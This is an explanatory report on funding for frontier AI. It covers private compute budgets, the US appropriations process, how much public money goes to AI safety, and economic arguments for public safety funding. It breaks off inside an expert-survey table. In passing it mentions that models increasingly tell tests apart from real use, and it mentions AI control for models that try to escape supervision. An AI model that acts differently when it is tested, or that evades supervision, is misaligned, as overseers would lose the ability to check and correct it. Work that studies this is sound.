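# Public funding and political agreement for frontier AI development and safety research

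## Who pays for frontier AI and how governments decide what to spend

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, these are the models behind products such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Private companies pay nearly all the cost of building them. Governments fund a small part of the research on whether the systems are safe, and they write any rules developers must follow. They make both kinds of decision using procedures that legislatures set long before anyone trained a large model. The American procedures matter most because the largest developers are in the United States. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

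The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the loose term "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose, however well it reads them. Which systems count as "frontier" depends on the date, so a law or budget line that describes today's frontier by a fixed measure will describe ordinary systems a few years later.

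Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training them on better data or teaching them to work on a task for hours. Safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes testing, such as checking before release whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and one piece of work can serve both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably certainly makes it easier to sell and probably also makes it safer.

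### What the money buys

The largest cost is computing power, or compute: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of text and other data through these chips and adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the economics of the field, estimates the cost of one training run like this:

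cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. For illustration, a run that needs 10^26 operations, at 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. This covers only the final run. Developers also need chips for earlier experimental runs, which Epoch AI leaves out of its final-run estimates, and later to serve customers.

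Skilled staff are the other scarce input. Few people have trained models at this scale, and the companies bid against each other for them. Even so, Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The evidence for Anthropic was weak at the time because it came from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Anthropic's later accounts support the finding, though. A government that wants to test frontier models has to buy the same chips and hire from the same small pool of people.

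### How much private money there is

Four large technology companies build most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts of 2026 capital spending, which is money for long-lasting buildings and equipment.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast in October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
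| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, up 84% in a year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and calls all of it AI-related. But the two totals are nearly the same, and company-wide capital spending also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses, so it is safer to read both as upper limits on AI spending. The funding is also less secure than its size suggests. Business Standard reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in a day after they announced their results.

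The specialist developers mostly rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and pay cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google for it. Adding the developers' compute bills to the cloud companies' capital spending would therefore count some of the same chips twice.

Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a planned share listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion, and an operating loss of $693 million. Those figures imply operating costs of about $17 billion, a little over half of which went on compute and infrastructure. The net loss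 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose mainly because investors' convertible notes gained value as the company did.

Customers' payments nearly covered Anthropic's running costs, and investors and lenders pay for its expansion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both also sell Anthropic computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, but its breakdown doesn't list safety research separately. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic has up to $807 billion in contracts for future computing power and other infrastructure, compared with about $132 billion in cash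 and investments. Anthropic can cancel some of those contracts, so it may spend less.

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic spends $50 million in about eleven hours. Epoch AI also calculates that compute spending is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. By comparison, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across the nonmedical sciences, about $8.8 billion for all of fiscal year 2026, according to figures in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing.

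Governments once paid for most AI research. In the 1950s the US Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, and in the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. A university team could still lead the field in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two consumer graphics cards to train the image-recognition network that set off the present boom. Google hired all three the following year. Results kept improving as developers used more computing power, and the cost outgrew what research grants could cover. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. According to the House Science Committee, the National Science Foundation was still the largest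 federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences in fiscal year 2024.

### A $50 million programme in Washington

Suppose officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, want $50 million a year for a new programme to test frontier models. They start more than a year before they could spend anything. NIST submits the proposal to the Commerce Department, which submits it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB can reduce or reject it. If the proposal survives, it goes into the president's request to Congress. The request is due by law in early February, but the one for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, arrived in April.

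The administration's budget request does not authorize spending, and Congress often departs from it. For 2027 the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, down from the $1,847.1 million that Congress enacted for 2026. About two thirds of that cut comes from removing one-time projects that members of Congress had added. Within the request, AI funding would rise from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, including an increase for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Congress can also reject structural changes. For 2026 the administration proposed folding the NSF's education account into its research account, but Congress kept them separate.

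Authorisation is handled separately, by the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. They can write a bill that creates the testing programme, sets its purpose and authorises $50 million a year for it. If both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, the programme exists in law but still has no money. This step is not always necessary, because NIST already has broad legal authority to develop measurements and standards and could probably run the tests under that. However, an authorisation adds a mandate that an agency head cannot simply drop.

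Congress must appropriate the money. It divides yearly spending among twelve bills, and the one for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies covers NIST and the NSF. The appropriations committees set a ceiling for each bill, so another $50 million for AI testing has to come out of something else under the same ceiling, perhaps a space mission or a grant to local police. Both chambers must pass the bill, and the president must sign it. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes 60 of 100 votes, which neither party usually has alone. An ordinary spending bill therefore has several veto points, the term political scientists use for people or bodies that can each block a decision alone.

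The finished law may not mention the programme. It may give only a total for a whole account, such as the one for NIST's laboratories, which received $1,249.2 million in 2026. The division within the account usually appears in an explanatory statement, a separate document that the committees write to go with the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), for example, posted the text and the statement as two files when it published its Commerce, Justice and Science bill for 2027 on 12 November. The statement's figures do not bind the agency unless the act itself adopts them. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency may generally decide how to divide a lump sum, whatever the committees wrote alongside the act. Agencies mostly follow the statement anyway, because they will need the same committees to approve their funding the next year.

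After the president signs, OMB apportions the money, releasing it to the agency in parts, by quarter or by project. Federal law forbids officials to spend more than OMB has apportioned, so the programme stalls if OMB holds the money back. Once the money is apportioned, NIST can obligate it by signing a contract for computing time, awarding a grant to a university or hiring staff. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, though the payments may follow months or years later. The appropriation also limits how long the agency has to obligate the money. Some accounts allow a single year, and whatever the agency has not obligated by 30 September is no longer available for new work.

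### When the yearly bills are late

Congress seldom finishes all twelve spending bills by 1 October. When it doesn't, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's level. President Trump signed the current one on 2 September 2026, and it expires on 11 December (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*). By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve bills for 2027 and the Senate none. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year if Congress does nothing by 11 December.

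A stopgap is nearly as bad as a refusal for the imaginary programme, because a stopgap's standard terms forbid agencies to start activities that had no money the year before. The White House sends Congress a list of the exceptions it wants, which are called anomalies. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes the list from late November, which includes $5 billion for a missile-defence system and $2 billion more for NASA's Moon programme. A $50 million testing programme could in principle be added, but it would need a sponsor willing to use its influence. OMB drew up its request for a stopgap that lasts until 31 March 2027, which would leave NIST six months of the fiscal year to start the work.

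Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and another short stopgap would leave the main decisions to them, according to the law firm Akin's analysis *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). They would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president.

Some federal spending, such as public pensions, is paid under standing laws rather than through the twelve annual bills. This is called mandatory spending. The administration's 2027 request for the NSF includes $900 million in new mandatory money for an Antarctic research ship, on top of $4.0 billion in annual appropriations. Congress can create mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that dates from 1974. Both chambers first agree on a budget resolution that instructs certain committees to change spending or revenue by stated amounts. Those committees draft the changes,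 and the Senate can pass the resulting bill by a simple majority because the procedure limits debate. A Senate rule lets members object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A reconciliation bill could therefore provide $50 million for testing AI far more easily than it could require companies to submit to the tests. The money can last for several years without a new vote, though it may have had the support of only one party. Members of the appropriations committees also object that this money bypasses them, and Akin reports that the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 moves $69 billion from reconciliation back into the ordinary budget.

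### Regulation, and budgets in a parliament

In the United States, rules for AI developers can come from a statute, an executive order or a voluntary agreement. A statute has to get through both chambers and past the president, as a spending bill does. It often leaves the details to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes comments and issues a final version that companies can challenge in court. An executive order is quicker and directs federal agencies from the day the president signs it, but it can bind private companies only as far as an existing statute allows, and the next president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A voluntary agreement is quicker still, but the government typically can't penalize a company that breaks it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most efforts to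 manage AI risk remained voluntary, while a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. None of these routes automatically gives a government the staff to check compliance. If Congress ordered NIST to test every frontier model, for example, NIST would still need an appropriation to do it.

A British-style parliamentary system has far fewer points at which a budget can be blocked. The government holds office because it commands a majority in the lower house, and the finance ministry agrees a budget with each department, often for several years at once. Parliament then votes on the result. In Britain, the House of Commons may reduce the government's spending proposals but may not increase them, and a government that lost the vote on its budget would normally fall. Ministers would therefore do the hard bargaining over a $50 million testing programme in private,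 and once the finance ministry agreed, Parliament would almost certainly approve the money. In a coalition government, the parties may have to agree among themselves first. This concentration of power also makes the programme easy to cancel, because a new government, or the same one under a new finance minister, can end it without the opposition's support.

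## What counts as public funding for AI and for AI safety

The imaginary $50 million testing programme would be easy to count because one agency would run it for one stated purpose. Most public money for AI is harder to trace because it reaches researchers and companies through several channels. Agencies often publish yearly AI figures for grants, government laboratories and computing access. Purchases, loans, tax relief and equity stakes can cost more, but their cost is much harder to find in a budget.

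### How the money moves

A grant pays a team outside government, usually at a university, for research that the team proposed. The government receives no product, and the team normally publishes its results. NSF spends most of its money this way. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF expects to fund 8% of the proposals competing for its awards in all fields, down from 19% in 2025. Companies sometimes share the cost of a grant. NSF put $75 million into a project led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for scientists, and the chip maker NVIDIA put in $77 million.

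CAISI is part of NIST, a government laboratory that employs its own researchers. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $16.1 million more for CAISI, which would create 34 posts with an average salary of about $146,000. Pay and benefits would account for about a third of the increase in the first year, research contracts for $3.0 million and equipment for $1.8 million.

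Computing access gives researchers the use of chips, data and models instead of money. The main American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF is setting up an operations centre to coordinate NAIRR's providers and run a single portal for users. Congress gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Companies also contribute computing power and models, so researchers get more from NAIRR than its appropriation would buy.

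When an agency buys AI, it pays for something it will use itself. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though it could spend much less.

A government loan looks small in the American budget, because officials record only the loss they expect:

cost = amount lent − present value of expected repayments

If the Energy Department lends $1 billion and expects repayments worth $970 million in today's money, the budget records a cost of $30 million. In November 2025 the department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. Few people would call this loan AI funding, although the reactor will help supply a company that builds data centres.

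Tax relief costs the government revenue, and no agency has to request it each year. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $42 million a year, worth about $191 million today at 5% interest, so the immediate deduction is worth about $19 million more. If a quarter of the four large technology companies' 2026 capital spending qualified, they would gain about $3.5 billion, or five times NSF's AI request. The true gain per $1 billion is probably smaller, because the older rules already allowed larger deductions in the early years.

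When the government takes an equity stake, it buys part of a company and may get its money back. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, paying with money it had already awarded to the company under other programmes. Adding the stake to those awards would count the same money twice.

### Sorting a programme by its purpose

Any of these channels can carry money for capability research, for safety research, or for the use of AI in some other work, such as reading medical scans. Three questions help to sort a programme:

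- What do the responsible officials say it is for?
- What will exist at the end that did not exist before?
- Who gains from it?

A programme's output deserves the most weight, because officials choose their stated aims partly to win votes. NIST, for example, justifies CAISI's funding increase by appealing to "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", but measures the programme's performance by the number of published reports on tests of frontier models. It expects eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without.

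By this test, a programme is safety research if it produces knowledge of harms or ways to reduce them, and capability research if it produces more capable systems or the data and tools for building them. The third category covers everything else people do with AI. For example, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $135 million for its data science office, funding that Mondaq (2026) includes in a summary of AI provisions in the 2026 spending laws. The money is meant to speed up biomedical research. The Allen Institute's project also has a scientific purpose, but its main output is new AI models, so it belongs with capability research.

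The test is less conclusive when one output serves two purposes. Suppose NSF pays a university team to stop language models from inventing facts, and a developer adds the team's method to its product. Both the developer and its users benefit, so it helps to look at which failures the team measures. If the team tests whether models deceive users or give out dangerous instructions, the grant funds safety research even if a company profits from it. If the team measures only accuracy on customers' tasks, the work is closer to product development. Many grants would fund both kinds of work, and it seems reasonable to include them in a broad count of safety research but not a narrow one.

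A military contract with a developer usually pays for the use of AI, as when the Defense Department buys access to an existing model to summarise intelligence reports. The same contract might also pay the developer to train a new model for classified work, which is capability research, or to check whether an enemy could trick the model into leaking secrets, which is safety research. Outsiders can rarely see how much of a contract goes to each purpose. Unless the safety testing is priced separately, a cautious count would leave the whole contract out of the safety total.

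Government evaluations of foreign models are more controversial. NIST wants CAISI to analyse frontier models from China, and in September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It tested how easily users could make the models obey malicious requests, which is plainly safety research. It also compared their cost and performance with those of American models, which mainly helps the government judge a competitor. But performance and safety are hard to separate, since a model that is good at hacking is also more dangerous. On balance the evaluation counts as safety research, because CAISI would need much the same staff and tests to examine an American model. However, a government that tested only foreign models would learn little about the systems most of its citizens use.

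### Why the totals disagree

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, tried to add up federal spending on AI research but found no "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" of what Congress authorised and appropriated (SCSP, 2024). It estimated the total at roughly $3 billion a year, compared with the $32 billion by 2026 that a national commission had recommended.

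SCSP also compiled a table of civilian agencies' requests for 2025. The table includes the whole $1.5 billion budget of a health research agency and $900 million for an NSF directorate that also works on other technologies. It also lists NSF's AI total of $729 million, which overlaps with the directorate's budget. SCSP rightly doesn't add up the rows, which come to about $12.7 billion, four times its own estimate. The table has only a dash for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

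Much of the difficulty arises because Congress scatters AI provisions across the spending bills. The Federation of American Scientists found 65 in the Senate's proposals for fiscal year 2024 and 44 in the House's. They ranged from a robotic milking machine to $86 million for border surveillance towers. Many specified no sum and only encouraged an agency to try AI or requested a report. The 2026 laws that Mondaq summarises follow the same pattern.

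NSF does publish an AI total, which includes school and university education as well as research. NSF warns that this total may overlap with its figures for other topics. In its request for 2026, NSF assigned less than half of the AI money to the computing directorate and raised the biology directorate's share from $20 million to $50 million. The AI total rose 52%, from $635.7 million in 2024 to $965.2 million in 2025, although the agency's overall budget did not grow. NSF probably both shifted money towards AI and began to label more projects as AI.

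None of these totals includes a separate figure for safety. NSF mentions "interpretability, control and robustness" once in its plans for 2027, in a list of about eleven research areas that includes computer vision and robotics. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. NSF doesn't give a separate sum for any area on the list.

Sources can give different budget figures for even a single small programme. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members say that Congress allocated $10 million for CAISI in 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement as providing "up to $10,000,000", which is a ceiling. NIST gives CAISI's base as $11 million. For all of NIST's AI work, Congress set a minimum of $55 million and NIST reports $56.0 million.

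These differences are small, but the gap between appropriations and obligations can be large. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 and obligated $38.2 million. For 2026 it expects to obligate $70.0 million, more than its appropriation, because it can still use money left from earlier years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed that in June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's spending plan for that year. Authorisations can also mislead, because they can be much larger than the appropriations requested. The House Science Committee notes that Congress authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, almost five times the annual appropriation that the administration requested.

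### The sums for 2026 and 2027

These are the main civilian sums for AI research, in millions of dollars. Congress had not enacted any of the 2027 figures by 30 November 2026. Indented lines are part of the line above them, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all AI | 655.2 (request) | 655.2 | Capability and other uses, some safety |
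| – NAIRR | 30 | – | Capability |
| NIST, all AI | 56.0 | 73.0 | Measurement and safety |
| – CAISI | 10–11 | 27 | Safety |
| Energy Department, scientific data for AI | 150 (one-off, from a 2025 law) | – | Capability and science |
| NIH data science office | 135 | – | Biomedical research |

NSF's figure for 2026 is the least reliable. NSF had not published its final AI spending for that year when it sent Congress its 2027 request in April 2026, so the table uses the administration's original request. But Congress gave NSF overall more than twice the $3.9 billion the administration requested for 2026, so actual AI spending was probably higher and may have been closer to the 2025 figure of $965.2 million.

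The Energy Department's $150 million pays for cleaning and organising scientific data so that AI systems can use it. The House Science Committee lists it under the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, though Congress approved the money four months before the president launched the mission. The same law provided $115 million for AI at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, but the table leaves this money out because it isn't civilian. The table also omits the Energy Department's regular yearly spending on AI research. A complete total would be considerably larger, and the share spent on safety would almost certainly be smaller.

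### How much of it pays for safety

A narrow definition counts only CAISI, the one line in the table whose main output is tests for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in frontier models. A broad definition counts all of NIST's AI work, which also includes standards and general measurement, plus the part of NSF's AI research that concerns safety. NSF doesn't publish the amount it spends on that part, so the broad figure has to assume a share. One tenth is a generous assumption, since NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, run with the charity Open Philanthropy, made its first awards in 2023, totalling $10.9 million, less than 2% of NSF's AI total for the following year.

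For 2027, NSF's and NIST's AI lines come to $728.2 million together, and the shares are:

narrow share = 27 ÷ 728.2 = 3.7%

broad share = (73.0 + 65.5) ÷ 728.2 = 19%

The last column of the next table compares each sum with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was about $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026.

| Definition and year | Safety money ($ million) | Share of NSF and NIST AI money | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
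|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 2026 | 11 | 1.5% | 2.4 hours |
| Narrow, 2027 request | 27 | 3.7% | 6 hours |
| Broad, 2026 | 122 | 17% | 27 hours |
| Broad, 2027 request | 139 | 19% | 31 hours |

The broad share depends heavily on how much of NSF's AI research is assumed to be safety work. If safety takes up 5% of that research, the broad share for 2027 is 14.5%, and if it takes up 20%, the share is 28%. The narrow share depends more on what Congress does. If Congress gives CAISI the full $27 million but also keeps NSF's AI spending at its 2025 level, the narrow share would be 2.6%, because the total would be larger. Cuts to other research can also raise the share, so the dollar amounts better measure how much safety work the government can pay for.

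The comparison with private spending is more robust because the gap is so wide. The four large technology companies expect to spend about $5,300 on buildings and equipment in 2026 for every dollar in the broad 2027 safety figure, and about $27,000 for every dollar in the narrow figure. Even if only half of that spending went to AI, the ratios would still be in the thousands.

These ratios compare public safety money with private spending of all kinds. A comparison with private safety spending would be more informative, but nobody has a reliable total for the industry. If 1% of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 went on safety research, the company spent about $59 million on it in six months, more than twice what the administration wants to give CAISI for a year.

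## The argument that safety research needs public money

Developers could easily outspend governments on safety research, and some probably do already. The argument for public money therefore has to explain why such rich companies would still spend too little on it. It has four steps:

1. Safety findings spill over, meaning that rivals can use them without paying for them.
2. A developer bears only part of the harm its system could cause.
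3. Developers therefore spend less on safety research than would be best for society.
4. Public money can close the gap.

Spillovers and external harm are separate problems, and either could cause underfunding without the other.

### Why companies underfund research

The economic argument predates the AI industry. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson of the RAND Corporation compared the value of research to society with its value to whoever pays for it. Society gains from more basic research as long as another dollar spent on it produces more value than it would elsewhere. A company stops spending sooner, when another dollar no longer raises its own profits.

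*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect companies to do too little research. Research is risky, the company can keep only part of the benefit, and a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. Findings are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they know it, and by then they don't need to pay. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal can withstand high heat. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for that reason and any inventor who goes on to test similar metals, but no workable patent law could make them all pay.

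Much safety research resembles those metal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Every developer can use that finding to design better tests, and nobody can charge for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Once a benchmark is public, regulators, customers and rival developers can all rely on it, regardless of who paid for it.

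Nelson later reconsidered his paper in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*. He thought most of it had held up, but he had not expected some organisations to manage to patent basic results. A developer can also keep a finding secret. Patents and secrecy reduce spillovers, but Arrow pointed out that they also leave the finding underused. Underuse is worse for safety than for most inventions, because if one developer learns how to stop a model from helping to make a weapon and keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay dangerous.

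### Two developers and one safety method

Suppose two developers of equal size, A and B, could both use a test that reveals when a model is hiding a dangerous ability. If they spend x million dollars on the test between them, it prevents harm worth, in millions of dollars:

harm avoided = 40 × √x

Because of the square root, each extra dollar avoids less harm than the one before. When spending is x million dollars, the next dollar avoids 20 ÷ √x dollars of harm. For society as a whole, more spending is worthwhile until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens at $400 million.

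Now suppose each developer bears 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public bears the other 60%. The next dollar then saves each developer only 4 ÷ √x dollars. Neither wants total spending to exceed $16 million, so if A has already spent that much, B spends nothing.

| Who bears the harm | Total spending ($ million) | Harm avoided ($ million) | Net gain to society ($ million) |
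|---|---|---|---|
| Best result for society, whoever bears it | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| A and B, half each | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| A and B 20% each, the public 60% | 16 | 160 | 144 |

In this example, spillovers alone reduce spending from $400 million to $100 million, and external harm reduces it further to $16 million. A government that wanted the best result would add $384 million, which would avoid another $640 million of harm. It would have to pay the full $400 million if A and B withdrew their own money in response. They would have good reason to do so, because at that level of spending another dollar saves each of them only 20 cents.

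The government also has to know how well the test works. If the test prevented only half as much harm, the best total spending would be $100 million. If the government still raised the total to $400 million, it would prevent $400 million of harm, so society would gain nothing overall, which is slightly worse than if the government had left A and B alone. Arrow recognised this difficulty and thought that governments could at best estimate future returns on research from past ones, but safety research on frontier models has a very short track record.

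### How much of the harm developers would pay for

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares AI's potential harms to those of pollution and tobacco, which fall largely on people outside the companies responsible. It adds that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harms that would come much later. Courts can correct some of this by making a developer pay damages, but a company can't pay more than it has. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim but many start-ups might not. Anthropic's cash and investments would now cover such a claim, but not the cost of a severe pandemic.

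Developers have some reason to prevent harm to outsiders, because an accident could drive customers away. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But an accident would also damage the reputation of the whole industry. Trout notes that public and regulatory hostility hurt every American nuclear operator after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A developer that takes fewer precautions can therefore benefit from its rivals' caution and leave them with part of the damage if it causes an accident.

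This makes underfunding likely, but nobody has measured it well. According to the 2025 safety report, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. Tassey (2005) complains in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that economists rarely define or measure underinvestment in any industry. He also distinguishes spending too little in total from spending on the wrong things, and the evidence on AI fits the second problem better.

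Trout cites several signs that developers neglect rare catastrophes. Press reports describe companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities, or running them only after release. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team doing this research the following year. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should get more or much more priority. However, the survey measures opinion, the press reports cover only a few companies, and Trout has an interest in the conclusion because he works for a company that insures AI.

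### What customers already pay for

An obvious objection is that customers want reliable products. Trout agrees that a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts, such as a false refund policy, would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Competition should therefore lead developers to spend a good deal on safety where errors are frequent and annoy customers.

The market may produce too little safety spending by the developers of the underlying models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer sells access to its model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency, and then bargains with each agency over the price. Each agency can then add safety training that benefits only itself, before the agencies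 compete for travellers. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because safety training lowers an agency's costs and so lets it gain at the others' expense. The developer may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of its safety training after bargaining.

Tsoy's result comes from a theoretical model of everyday errors that deliberately leaves out catastrophes, which customers have even less reason to pay to prevent. A travel agency gains almost nothing when a developer checks whether its AI model could help someone make a nerve agent. The objection therefore narrows the case for public money without defeating it. Governments have little reason to pay for work on everyday errors, such as mistakes about refund policies, but much more reason to pay for tests of rare and severe dangers.

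Some safety research also helps developers release products sooner. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It later made chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, and developers have spent heavily on refining it without needing public grants. Trout reports that many experts doubt such refinements will be enough for much more capable systems, and many want research into entirely new designs. He considers it unclear how much research into such designs will be needed. This research is expensive at the start and may never lead to a product, so it is the kind Arrow expected companies to neglect most.

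Other safety work uses resources that the developer could sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the chance to 14%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. These probabilities are assumptions, but the losses and benefits would be divided similarly with other numbers. The laboratory and its customers would bear the losses while everyone benefited from the lower risk, so a laboratory with rivals would be reluctant to make this change alone.

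Gan also finds that a fixed share of computing power for safety works well under a range of assumptions, except when safety research also advances capability. Public funders face a similar problem, because safety research that speeds up products needs less public support and may bring dangerous abilities forward. A careful funder would therefore favour research with little commercial value.

### Whether governments could do it well

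Even if developers underfund safety research, a government might waste the money. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews serious theoretical objections to public research funding but finds that the evidence supports the usual presumption that markets alone would fund too little. That conclusion covers research in general. Frontier AI is harder for governments in practice because they don't own the models and few of their employees know how to test them.

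More money can help with staffing. An agency that can't match private salaries can give grants to universities and non-profits, and Arrow suggested contracts with individual researchers and independent institutes for similar reasons. Access to developers' models is harder to buy, because a developer can refuse any offer. Governments can offer incentives, such as a tax reduction for companies that submit models to independent tests, or require access by law. Without either, public money would still pay for research on models that anyone can download and examine, but that research would miss some of the dangers of the most capable systems.

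Philanthropy is another possible source of money. Arrow's argument covers it too, since he called for funding by "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". Charitable donors have also funded safety research early. Redwood Research, a non-profit with several philanthropic funders, developed AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it tries to escape supervision. Staff at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute later endorsed the approach.

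Nelson rejected the more general claim that industry and donors would fund all the research society needs. In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he pointed out that private drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded biology. The comparison is weaker for AI, where companies now lead much of the basic research as well. Philanthropic funding is small compared with the industry's spending and depends on a few donors who can change their minds. Donors also can't require access to a model. They may be enough for promising early ideas, but probably not for expensive security projects that last many years.

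### What researchers would fund

A funder also needs to know whether researchers have useful projects, which the economic argument doesn't show. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who described their background, about half worked in universities, most of the rest worked in companies or non-profits, and only one worked mainly for a government. Each person rated only areas they knew, about five on average.

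Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers ranked the areas by the product of their two average scores.

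| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
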